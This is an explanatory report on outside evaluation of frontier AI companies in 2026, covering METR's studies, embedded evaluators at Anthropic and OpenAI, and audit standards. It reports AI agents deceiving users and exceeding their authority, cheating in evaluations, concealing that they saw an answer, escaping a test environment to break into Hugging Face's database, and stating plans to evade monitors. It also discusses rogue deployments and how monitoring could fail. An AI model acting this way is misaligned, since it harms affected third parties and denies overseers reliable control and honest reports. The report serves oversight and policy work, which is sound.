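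Self-reports remained hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the most capable internal model thought they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure of 12 refers to individual output and the figure of 1.9 to the company's progress, so they need not conflict, but the staff's estimate would have been a poor guide to the company's progress.

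METR's findings do not clearly show that the August claim was false. They include models that Anthropic finished after the August report's period, and they compare the company with its own past, while the claim Benzinga reported compared it with the same company without AI. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be multiplying Anthropic's speed by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

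Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the investigation with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration had probably already been crossed. Whether she is right may depend on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part AI causes.

Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In May, METR could quote the survey's wording, so readers could judge for themselves whether the questions were biased. In November, readers had to rely much more on METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

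Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted they made METR's work harder to check, but argued the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to its safety framework.

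## METR's 2026 pilot assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision. METR chose the questions and drafted the answers itself, whereas Anthropic had done both before METR reviewed its risk reports. METR published its conclusions on 19 May as the *Frontier Risk Report*.

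### The company as the unit

The plan dates from autumn 2025, when METR's *Progress Report* (2025) proposed assessing "each company as an entity" at regular intervals and combining the results into a public judgement on the whole industry. The report linked to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which similarly proposed that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses.

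An evaluator assessing a company rather than a model has to find out how many agents are running internally, what they have permission to do and who watches them. The danger from these agents depends partly on those conditions, which aren't properties of the model. The same model is more dangerous in a company that lets it alter important systems unsupervised than in one that doesn't.

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about them.

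### The evidence METR collected

METR divided the problem into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence for each, some of it from the companies and some from METR's own work:

| Question | Information from the companies | METR's direct testing |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | How staff use agents internally | Six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks |
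| Would they attempt harm? | Incidents reported privately, training methods, results of the companies' own red-teaming | Cheating in METR's tasks and evaluations |
| Would safeguards stop them? | Model architecture, statements about training, descriptions of monitoring and what it had caught | Four benchmarks without written reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning, and a test of Anthropic's monitors |

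METR also used public information, such as system cards and reports of how models perform in ordinary work.

In MirrorCode, one of the benchmarks, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. The open-ended tasks ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Overall, agents did best where progress was easy to check, and much worse where they needed strategic judgement, stealth or a good understanding of an adversary. An agent would need these weaker skills to stay hidden from a company looking for it.

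METR documented 44 incidents and placed them on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an account of the report by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its confidence interval so that its result would not look "implausibly tight". This example shows why METR needed both scales, since the agent hid that it had seen the answer but had not gone out of its way to get it.

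The count of 44 incidents is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks those incidents came from or how many others went unnoticed. The total number of tasks must be very large, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked companies to record incidents systematically.

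### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

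"Motive" here means the aim of finishing a hard task or appearing to have finished it. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority for this purpose. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The reassuring part of the conclusion depends on the company starting an investigation, which requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. Secure AI Now notes that agents often had permissions comparable to an employee's, and that METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of the agents' actions.

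### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

Google told METR that its staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". This shows the models are useful, but a person could still be directing every step. The benchmarks and open-ended tasks gave METR a better idea of what agents could do alone.

Company experience can also reveal capabilities that the tests miss, because an evaluator with a few weeks may not get the best performance out of a model, while employees have had longer to try and good reasons to succeed. If agents could already run long strategic projects, someone at the company would probably have noticed. METR considered such "noteworthy absences of evidence" when it judged capabilities, though they are weaker evidence if a company might not have told METR what it had seen.

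According to Secure AI Now, 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating, so the raw count overstated genuine successes by about a fifth. The cheating was also evidence about the models' motives, and reports of similar behaviour in the companies' own work made it harder to dismiss as a quirk of METR's tests. METR put little weight on benchmarks designed to measure a model's propensity to misbehave, or on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment.

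The evidence on monitoring depended more on the companies. METR thought monitoring a model's chain of thought was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks. Information about the models' architecture indicated that none of the four companies' best models could do long chains of serial reasoning without writing them out. Testing alone could not have established this, since a model might do badly on purpose. But an evaluator can't tell from the architecture how much a model can achieve in the shorter chains it can do silently, so METR used four benchmarks to measure this.

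In METR's earlier experiments, models tried to solve a science problem while convincing an automated monitor that they were working on another subject. When they needed to reason to solve the problem, they nearly always stated prominently in their reasoning that they planned to evade the monitor. This supports METR's view of monitoring, as long as training has not taught the models to leave such plans out.

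The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's first checklist answer in 2025 had understated the pressure on its model's chain of thought, and OpenAI had accidentally graded chains of thought. A company could make either mistake and still be telling the truth about its intentions. METR's experiments tested how misleading written reasoning can be, which provided some check on the companies' statements but could not show how each company had trained its models.

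The companies could also report what their monitors had caught, but not what the monitors had missed. To look for misses, METR had a researcher work inside Anthropic and test its monitors. It did not do this at the other three companies, so it had less direct evidence for its judgement of their monitoring.

METR says this breadth of evidence and depth of access let it put a bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. That seems right for capabilities, where the companies' experience and METR's tests overlapped substantially. On training and monitoring, METR still relied on the companies for facts it could not check as thoroughly.

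### Why not wait for a release?

In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. A developer's agents can sabotage its research or break into other systems before the model is released, so a review at launch comes after the company has taken these risks.

Events later in 2026 illustrated the argument. In July, OpenAI disclosed that versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, together with a more capable unreleased model, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts that OpenAI had also withdrawn another unreleased model from internal use after several incidents.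 METR had published a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but a review tied to that launch had no particular reason to cover the other models or OpenAI's test environment.

Even without an incident, a review tied to launches can miss models that a developer has trained but not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October and had released none of them by early November. When METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, before that model's release, Anthropic had already finished the first of the three and perhaps the second.

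Release-based assessment still has advantages. The evaluator examines a particular model, and someone else can later repeat the tests on it. A company, by contrast, keeps changing its models, permissions and monitors while an evaluator studies it, and the findings in the *Frontier Risk Report* were at least seven weeks old when it appeared. A release also gives the developer a decision to make. OpenAI could change its gpt-oss experiments in response to METR's criticism because it had not yet released the models. The pilot was not tied to a comparable decision, so a company could read its private report and change nothing.

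Whether to assess each model release or assess companies periodically also depends on the risk. If the concern is that a member of the public will use a model to make a weapon, release matters a great deal because it gives many more people access. Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible. METR claims that periodic company assessments are more promising for risks from misalignment, but its argument does not extend to every risk.

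One way to combine the two approaches is to treat internal deployment as a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a model moving from research to use by employees and then to use by outsiders, with a safety review before each move. Outside evaluators who took part in the review before employee use would have a specific model to examine and a decision to inform, and they would be involved earlier than they are now. But they could still miss changes that involve no new model, such as running ten times as many agents or giving them wider permissions. Some dangerous behaviour may also occur during research, before this review, as the Hugging Face attack did.

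Periodic assessment covers such gradual changes if it is frequent enough. Shlegeris classifies the pilot as an assessment of current risk and warns that current risks will probably look inconsequential until shortly before they become severe. A reassuring result may therefore go out of date quickly. The pilot ended about four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had warned that the danger was growing, but its assessment could not cover models that did not yet exist.

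METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026. These dates match METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so the second exercise may not have been a repeat of the four-company assessment. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment. Until that is feasible, they would accept periodic reviews with extra investigations after serious incidents or important changes. METR has continued to evaluate models before release.

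### No ranking of the four companies

According to Shlegeris, METR deliberately made it very hard to tell from the *Frontier Risk Report* which company was safest, partly by not saying which company some findings were about. This fits his general view that the prospect of a ranking discourages companies from sharing private information.

Anthropic let METR's researcher test its monitors from inside, and it is the only company that Secure AI Now names alongside specific weaknesses in monitoring. A company that refused such a test would have avoided this, which gives companies a reason to refuse. Incident counts would create a similar incentive, because a company that searched carefully and reported everything could look worse than one that hardly searched.

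Because METR avoided comparing the companies, the public cannot tell which company needs to improve. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, so at least one company presumably had a worse system than another, and customers and legislators would want to know which. The private reports at least let each company learn about its own problems.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Cotra says companies mainly learn about one another's safety work from public documents and need enough detail to try the methods themselves. An evaluator can publish some of this detail without naming the company, but the more exactly it describes a monitoring system, the more easily people in the industry can guess whose it is.

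The pilot's terms gave METR more independence than it had in its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. No company had the right to approve the final report, though each could redact its own appendices. But a company could withdraw without any public record that it had taken part. If the companies with the most to hide were the most likely to withdraw, an assessment of those that stayed would make the industry look safer than it was. The Decoder lists Amazon among the companies with which METR has run pilot risk assessments, although Amazon is not one of the four in the May report. Amazon may have taken part in a separate project, but it is hard for outsiders to know because companies could withdraw without a public record.

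## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company. According to Charnock and colleagues, he offered the team desks, company laptops, "ongoing access" and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that followed differ considerably from each other, and OpenAI's critics say its agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

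Evaluators had already run short red-teaming exercises inside both companies. Their access exposed weaknesses that the companies have since reported fully or partly fixing. Amodei was offering something broader, with no end date.

### GovAI's proposal

Charnock and most of his colleagues work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Later in September they set out in detail how embedded evaluation could work. They argue that outsiders who test a model over the internet cannot examine the monitors and permissions around it. A developer could build a copy of these systems for outsiders to test, but the real systems change constantly, and outsiders would struggle to check that the copy still matched.

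Evaluators on site can also follow up more easily when they find something unexpected. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but stayed six. They asked how the company had put together the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

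On-site work has a security advantage for the developer because evaluators use company machines and nobody has to send login details to another organisation. But evaluators in the building also overhear things. Charnock and colleagues suggest making evaluators wait before they can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they take paid work from a bank they have supervised. An evaluator under a similar rule could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to go straight to a rival.

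Under the proposal, evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would share with the evaluators.

The proposal begins with three areas. The first is the monitoring of internal agents, where evaluators would check whether the company watches the activity that matters, whether its monitors catch harmful behaviour, and whether somebody reviews the alerts properly. The second is security controls and permissions, where they would look for agents that have more tools, computing power or data than their work requires, and test whether the limits on agents work. The third is model alignment, from training to use.

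To assess alignment, evaluators with inside access can study checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that developers save. Checkpoints can reveal bad behaviour that increased during training but no longer shows in the finished model. During part of OpenAI's training of o3, for instance, the rate at which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators would also ask technical staff whether today's alignment methods will still work in three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready if they won't.

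Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with their evidence, the limits of what they could establish, and any recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. They would control the text, but the company could redact sensitive material. The evaluators would say whether any redactions affected their conclusions. The company would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and its reasons for declining the others.

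The company would make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accountable for its response to evaluators' concerns. That person might have reasons to play down an awkward finding, so serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues eventually want a way to escalate the worst cases to government, but they accept that this will be hard to arrange while companies take part voluntarily.

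### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic is therefore showing the information to evaluators, who will publish reasoned conclusions.

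UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier in October, though Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

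The tier affects how much readers can trust a favourable report. A reassuring result from SecureBio is weaker evidence because Anthropic could have blocked a worrying one. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports had the same weakness, but METR's new terms remove it.

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR presumably cannot see anything that those teams cannot. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. When METR published its 2025 review, it had interviewed only one employee.

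METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain categories of material, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may then describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

A short list of categories can still cover a lot of evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's November report, though the investigation began in August, so the October terms may not have governed all of it. Amodei had said in September that a company could redact commercially sensitive information, which could include almost any figure about a developer's rate of progress.

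### Accenture, and who pays

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, well above UK AISI's £66 million.

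Accenture's evaluators will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test the safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, though the details were "still being worked out". Anthropic said such access lets evaluators verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. A month later, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, so Accenture had apparently not yet reached that level of access.

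On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter sets three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern it, it should not have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

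The condition on other business is the hardest for Accenture to meet. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when its clients trust the products of companies like Anthropic. Anthropic is also funding the evaluation directly. Even if no payment depends on a particular finding, Accenture has a five-year programme to protect, which gives it a reason to avoid a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position as Enron's auditor.

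Anthropic says Accenture's commercial experience is an advantage because a company that installs AI for clients knows how businesses use it. That knowledge helps in judging risks to customers, but less in judging how Anthropic manages its internal agents. Accenture will also evaluate other developers, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic but will give it more clients among the companies it judges. Anthropic partly concedes the objection, saying that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

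METR was to take part using its own funding, and it says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding policy addresses the suspicion that Anthropic pays for its opinions, but not the concern about personal ties. Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing such ties rather than banning everyone who has them, since few people have the expertise to do the work.

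### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators when it dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The dispute became public in early October.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation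 of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang thought the remaining staff would conclude they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers it had fired had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. After the researchers published an open letter, OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained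 committed to embedding them.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't tell whether it dismissed people for a serious leak or used a minor one as a pretext. Either way, embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, and staff who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what employees may tell an evaluator.

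Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but for a narrower assessment than METR had proposed.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The company had chosen four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the announcement came the same week California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

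Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo has divided this question into four claims, which it will assess in two stages. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the material they can see includes relevant code and data, and records of reinforcement learning with the available reasoning and rewards. They can also query checkpoints. Apollo and OpenAI agree in advance on the claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

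METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR chooses what to look for and how. Mowshowitz quotes a footnote in which OpenAI says METR had proposed a broader survey. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, had not yet been agreed.

Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though the need to assess such models is one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also review the process by which test results inform release decisions, the step that outsiders have least influence over.

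Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it answers. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A team that helps fix a training run is badly placed to judge it independently, though Goodfire's work may well make the models safer.

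Apollo's publication terms are the most detailed of the four. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those for an exercise METR and Redwood carried out at OpenAI that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages from that exercise. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

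Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that the team had skipped a planned test to meet a deadline, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could check the records to see whether the test was run, or report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

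The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. But some facts about how people made a decision aren't in any record, and the rule gives OpenAI a good deal of control over which of those the public learns.

The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for its four assessors.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
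|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people; Amodei promised ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks, and about eight more planned for 2027 |
| Subject | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed questions about alignment and monitoring |
| Systems | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and records; no internal Slack |
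| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can speak to approved staff; others require OpenAI's involvement |
| Approval to publish | Not needed | Apollo can publish independent conclusions; Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some architecture details | Apollo: confidential information, including supporting evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
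| Explaining what is missing | METR can describe redactions and say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how redactions and unconfirmed statements limit its conclusions |

### Altman's pledge

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told WXPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The two are probably Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their work mention researchers who can provide context. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about the company might well give up then.

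Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the four organisations are good choices, but he says it does not meet the pledge. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its obligations under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement the largest developers signed in September, without mentioning Altman's promise. The three former employees agree that OpenAI is retreating from the pledge. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise". Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to do so after Altman's public commitment.

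OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most to the claims being assessed. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

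OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of the pilot, but it doesn't show that the pilot meets the pledge. Employees can normally message a colleague without asking the company first, and their access does not expire after six weeks. OpenAI could still keep the pledge by broadening the terms in 2027. It would probably struggle to argue that this is impractical, because Anthropic has already given METR access closer to what Altman described.

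One advantage of OpenAI's narrower approach is that readers should be able to spot omissions easily, because Apollo has said which four claims it will assess and will list the questions it couldn't answer. METR's subject at Anthropic is much wider, so readers may find it harder to notice what it didn't examine.

### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to use most of its capacity keeping up with the volume of documents an employee can see, while also designing its own tests. His experience with security audits leads him to expect that a small team will find real problems in the areas it reaches and know little about the rest. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the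 examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company because those examiners come in teams, rotate, and can draw on decades of examined process.

Evaluators' guidance and support matter as well as their number. American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, as Charnock and colleagues note. Those inspectors have detailed rules and the support of a government agency, while METR's team has to work out for itself what a good process looks like at a company whose systems keep changing.

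Six people can still do a lot if they choose carefully what to examine. Apollo's team will spend about 24 person-months on four claims, while the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming had about four person-months and access only to published documents. METR's team could likewise examine a few parts of Anthropic's process closely and state which parts it did not examine. Its findings would then be good evidence about the parts it examined but weak evidence about the company as a whole.

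Anthropic could pay to host more evaluators, but finding them may be harder. Six people would be between an eighth and just over a quarter of METR's staff, based on the January estimate of its size, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. Evaluators can use AI agents for some of the reading. METR and Redwood did this in the Hugging Face investigation because there was too much material for people to read, but the agents were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time, and recommend using several organisations where one lacks the expertise. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

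### If a company withdraws access

No regulator required Anthropic or OpenAI to let evaluators in, so either company could narrow their access or decline to renew it. The companies would be most tempted to do so after a damaging report. Companies that host evaluators also take a risk that others avoid, because an evaluator may find something embarrassing and a court may order the company to hand over the findings. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could discourage the developers who are most willing to take part while protecting those who refuse.

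A contract that sets out access rights before the work begins makes it harder for the company to restrict them halfway through because it dislikes where the evaluators are looking. Charnock and colleagues also want the contract to include a promise not to sue evaluators who stay within the agreed scope, and to protect evaluators' right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. Such terms can protect a current assessment, but they don't oblige the company to agree to another one.

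The other restraint on the companies is publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI have named their evaluators, so people would notice if an arrangement ended suddenly, whereas a withdrawal from METR's four-company pilot might have gone unnoticed. But a company can also narrow access gradually, by refusing a few more requests or approving fewer employees for interview. Evaluators can reveal this by listing in every report what they asked for and did not receive.

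## Audit standards and laws that require audits

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside evaluators access voluntarily. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor needs a standard, which can be the developer's own promises or an outside view of what is safe enough. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company does what its safety framework says, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk.

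### GovAI's proposal for compliance reviews

Homewood and several co-authors at GovAI point out that the staff who carry out a safety framework know far more about it than outsiders, and more than the board and most other employees. A review would tell those who know less whether the company keeps its promises. It might also lead the company to keep more of them, since research on other kinds of audit has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect to be audited.

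The proposal compares six kinds of reviewer, none of which has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms have reviewed compliance in many industries and are used to handling secrets, but they know little about the most advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand the models but, as of May 2025, had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a company wanting more than a minimal review could hire both a Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation. This costs more, and if the review goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which reviewer was responsible.

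Reviewers can draw on four kinds of evidence, which the proposal calls structural, procedural, operational and technical. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will look at every alert from its monitors within a day. An organisation chart shows who is responsible, and a written procedure shows what they should do. In an interview, a staff member may admit that alerts pile up at weekends. The system logs show how long each alert waited. The logs are the most convincing evidence but also among the most sensitive, and a company has some reason to worry about letting outsiders read them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

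The reviewer must also decide how to grade what they find. The easiest way is to mark the developer compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant with each commitment as written. This works badly for vague commitments, because two reviewers can read the same sentence differently.

Alternatively, the company can break each commitment into controls, specific measures that a reviewer can check. The proposal gives five controls for keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release: two team members monitor the safety case, the company has a procedure for escalating incidents, it has another for sorting user feedback, staff review the threat model every quarter, and they meet after each release. The reviewer checks a random set of controls and answers yes or no for each.

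The last method grades each process on five levels. For example, a company that has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities is at the first level if it does little or no forecasting. At the third level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. At the fifth, its forecasts are as good as those of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can recalculate their accuracy. This method accounts for quality more than the others do, but it is expensive and reviewers rarely use it to check compliance.

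The public would see little of the audit's results. In the most thorough version of the proposal, outsiders get a summary, key stakeholders get the details, and the company delays some of its plans until it complies in the most important areas. In the minimal version, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, and the company announces only that a review took place. The company could still advertise that review, but the public would learn almost nothing about safety from the announcement.

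### Full compliance with a weak framework

Suppose a developer promises to spend a week testing each new model's hacking skills, and to add safeguards if the model completes more than 90% of the test tasks. A new model completes 85%, so the developer releases it without safeguards. An auditor confirms from the logs that the tests lasted a week, that the score is right and that the correct executive approved the release. The developer has complied in full, but a model that scores 85% may already be dangerous, and a longer test might have pushed its score above 90%. In a compliance review, the auditor has no reason to raise either point.

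Developers' frameworks contain commitments that are almost impossible to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 policy, which said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on capabilities and safeguards, so Anthropic could have complied without consulting anyone. In its first framework, OpenAI called its risk thresholds "speculative" and expected to keep refining them, so a reviewer might have struggled to tell which threshold applied when OpenAI made a particular decision.

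A company can also fail a compliance review without being especially dangerous. One that holds only three of the four threat reviews its framework requires each year has broken a promise, but it may still manage risk better than a rival that promised none. So compliance grades are a poor way to compare companies unless the reader knows how demanding each framework is. Scores like SaferAI's provide some of that information.

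Many of METR's criticisms of Anthropic were about adequacy. A compliance reviewer might have been satisfied that Anthropic had surveyed its staff about automated research, but METR asked whether the survey supported the company's conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go beyond compliance. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The comparison with best practices partly tests whether the developer is doing enough, since a company can keep every promise and still lag behind its competitors. But if the whole industry is bad at something, such as looking for unknown dangers, a developer could match or beat its rivals and still do far too little.

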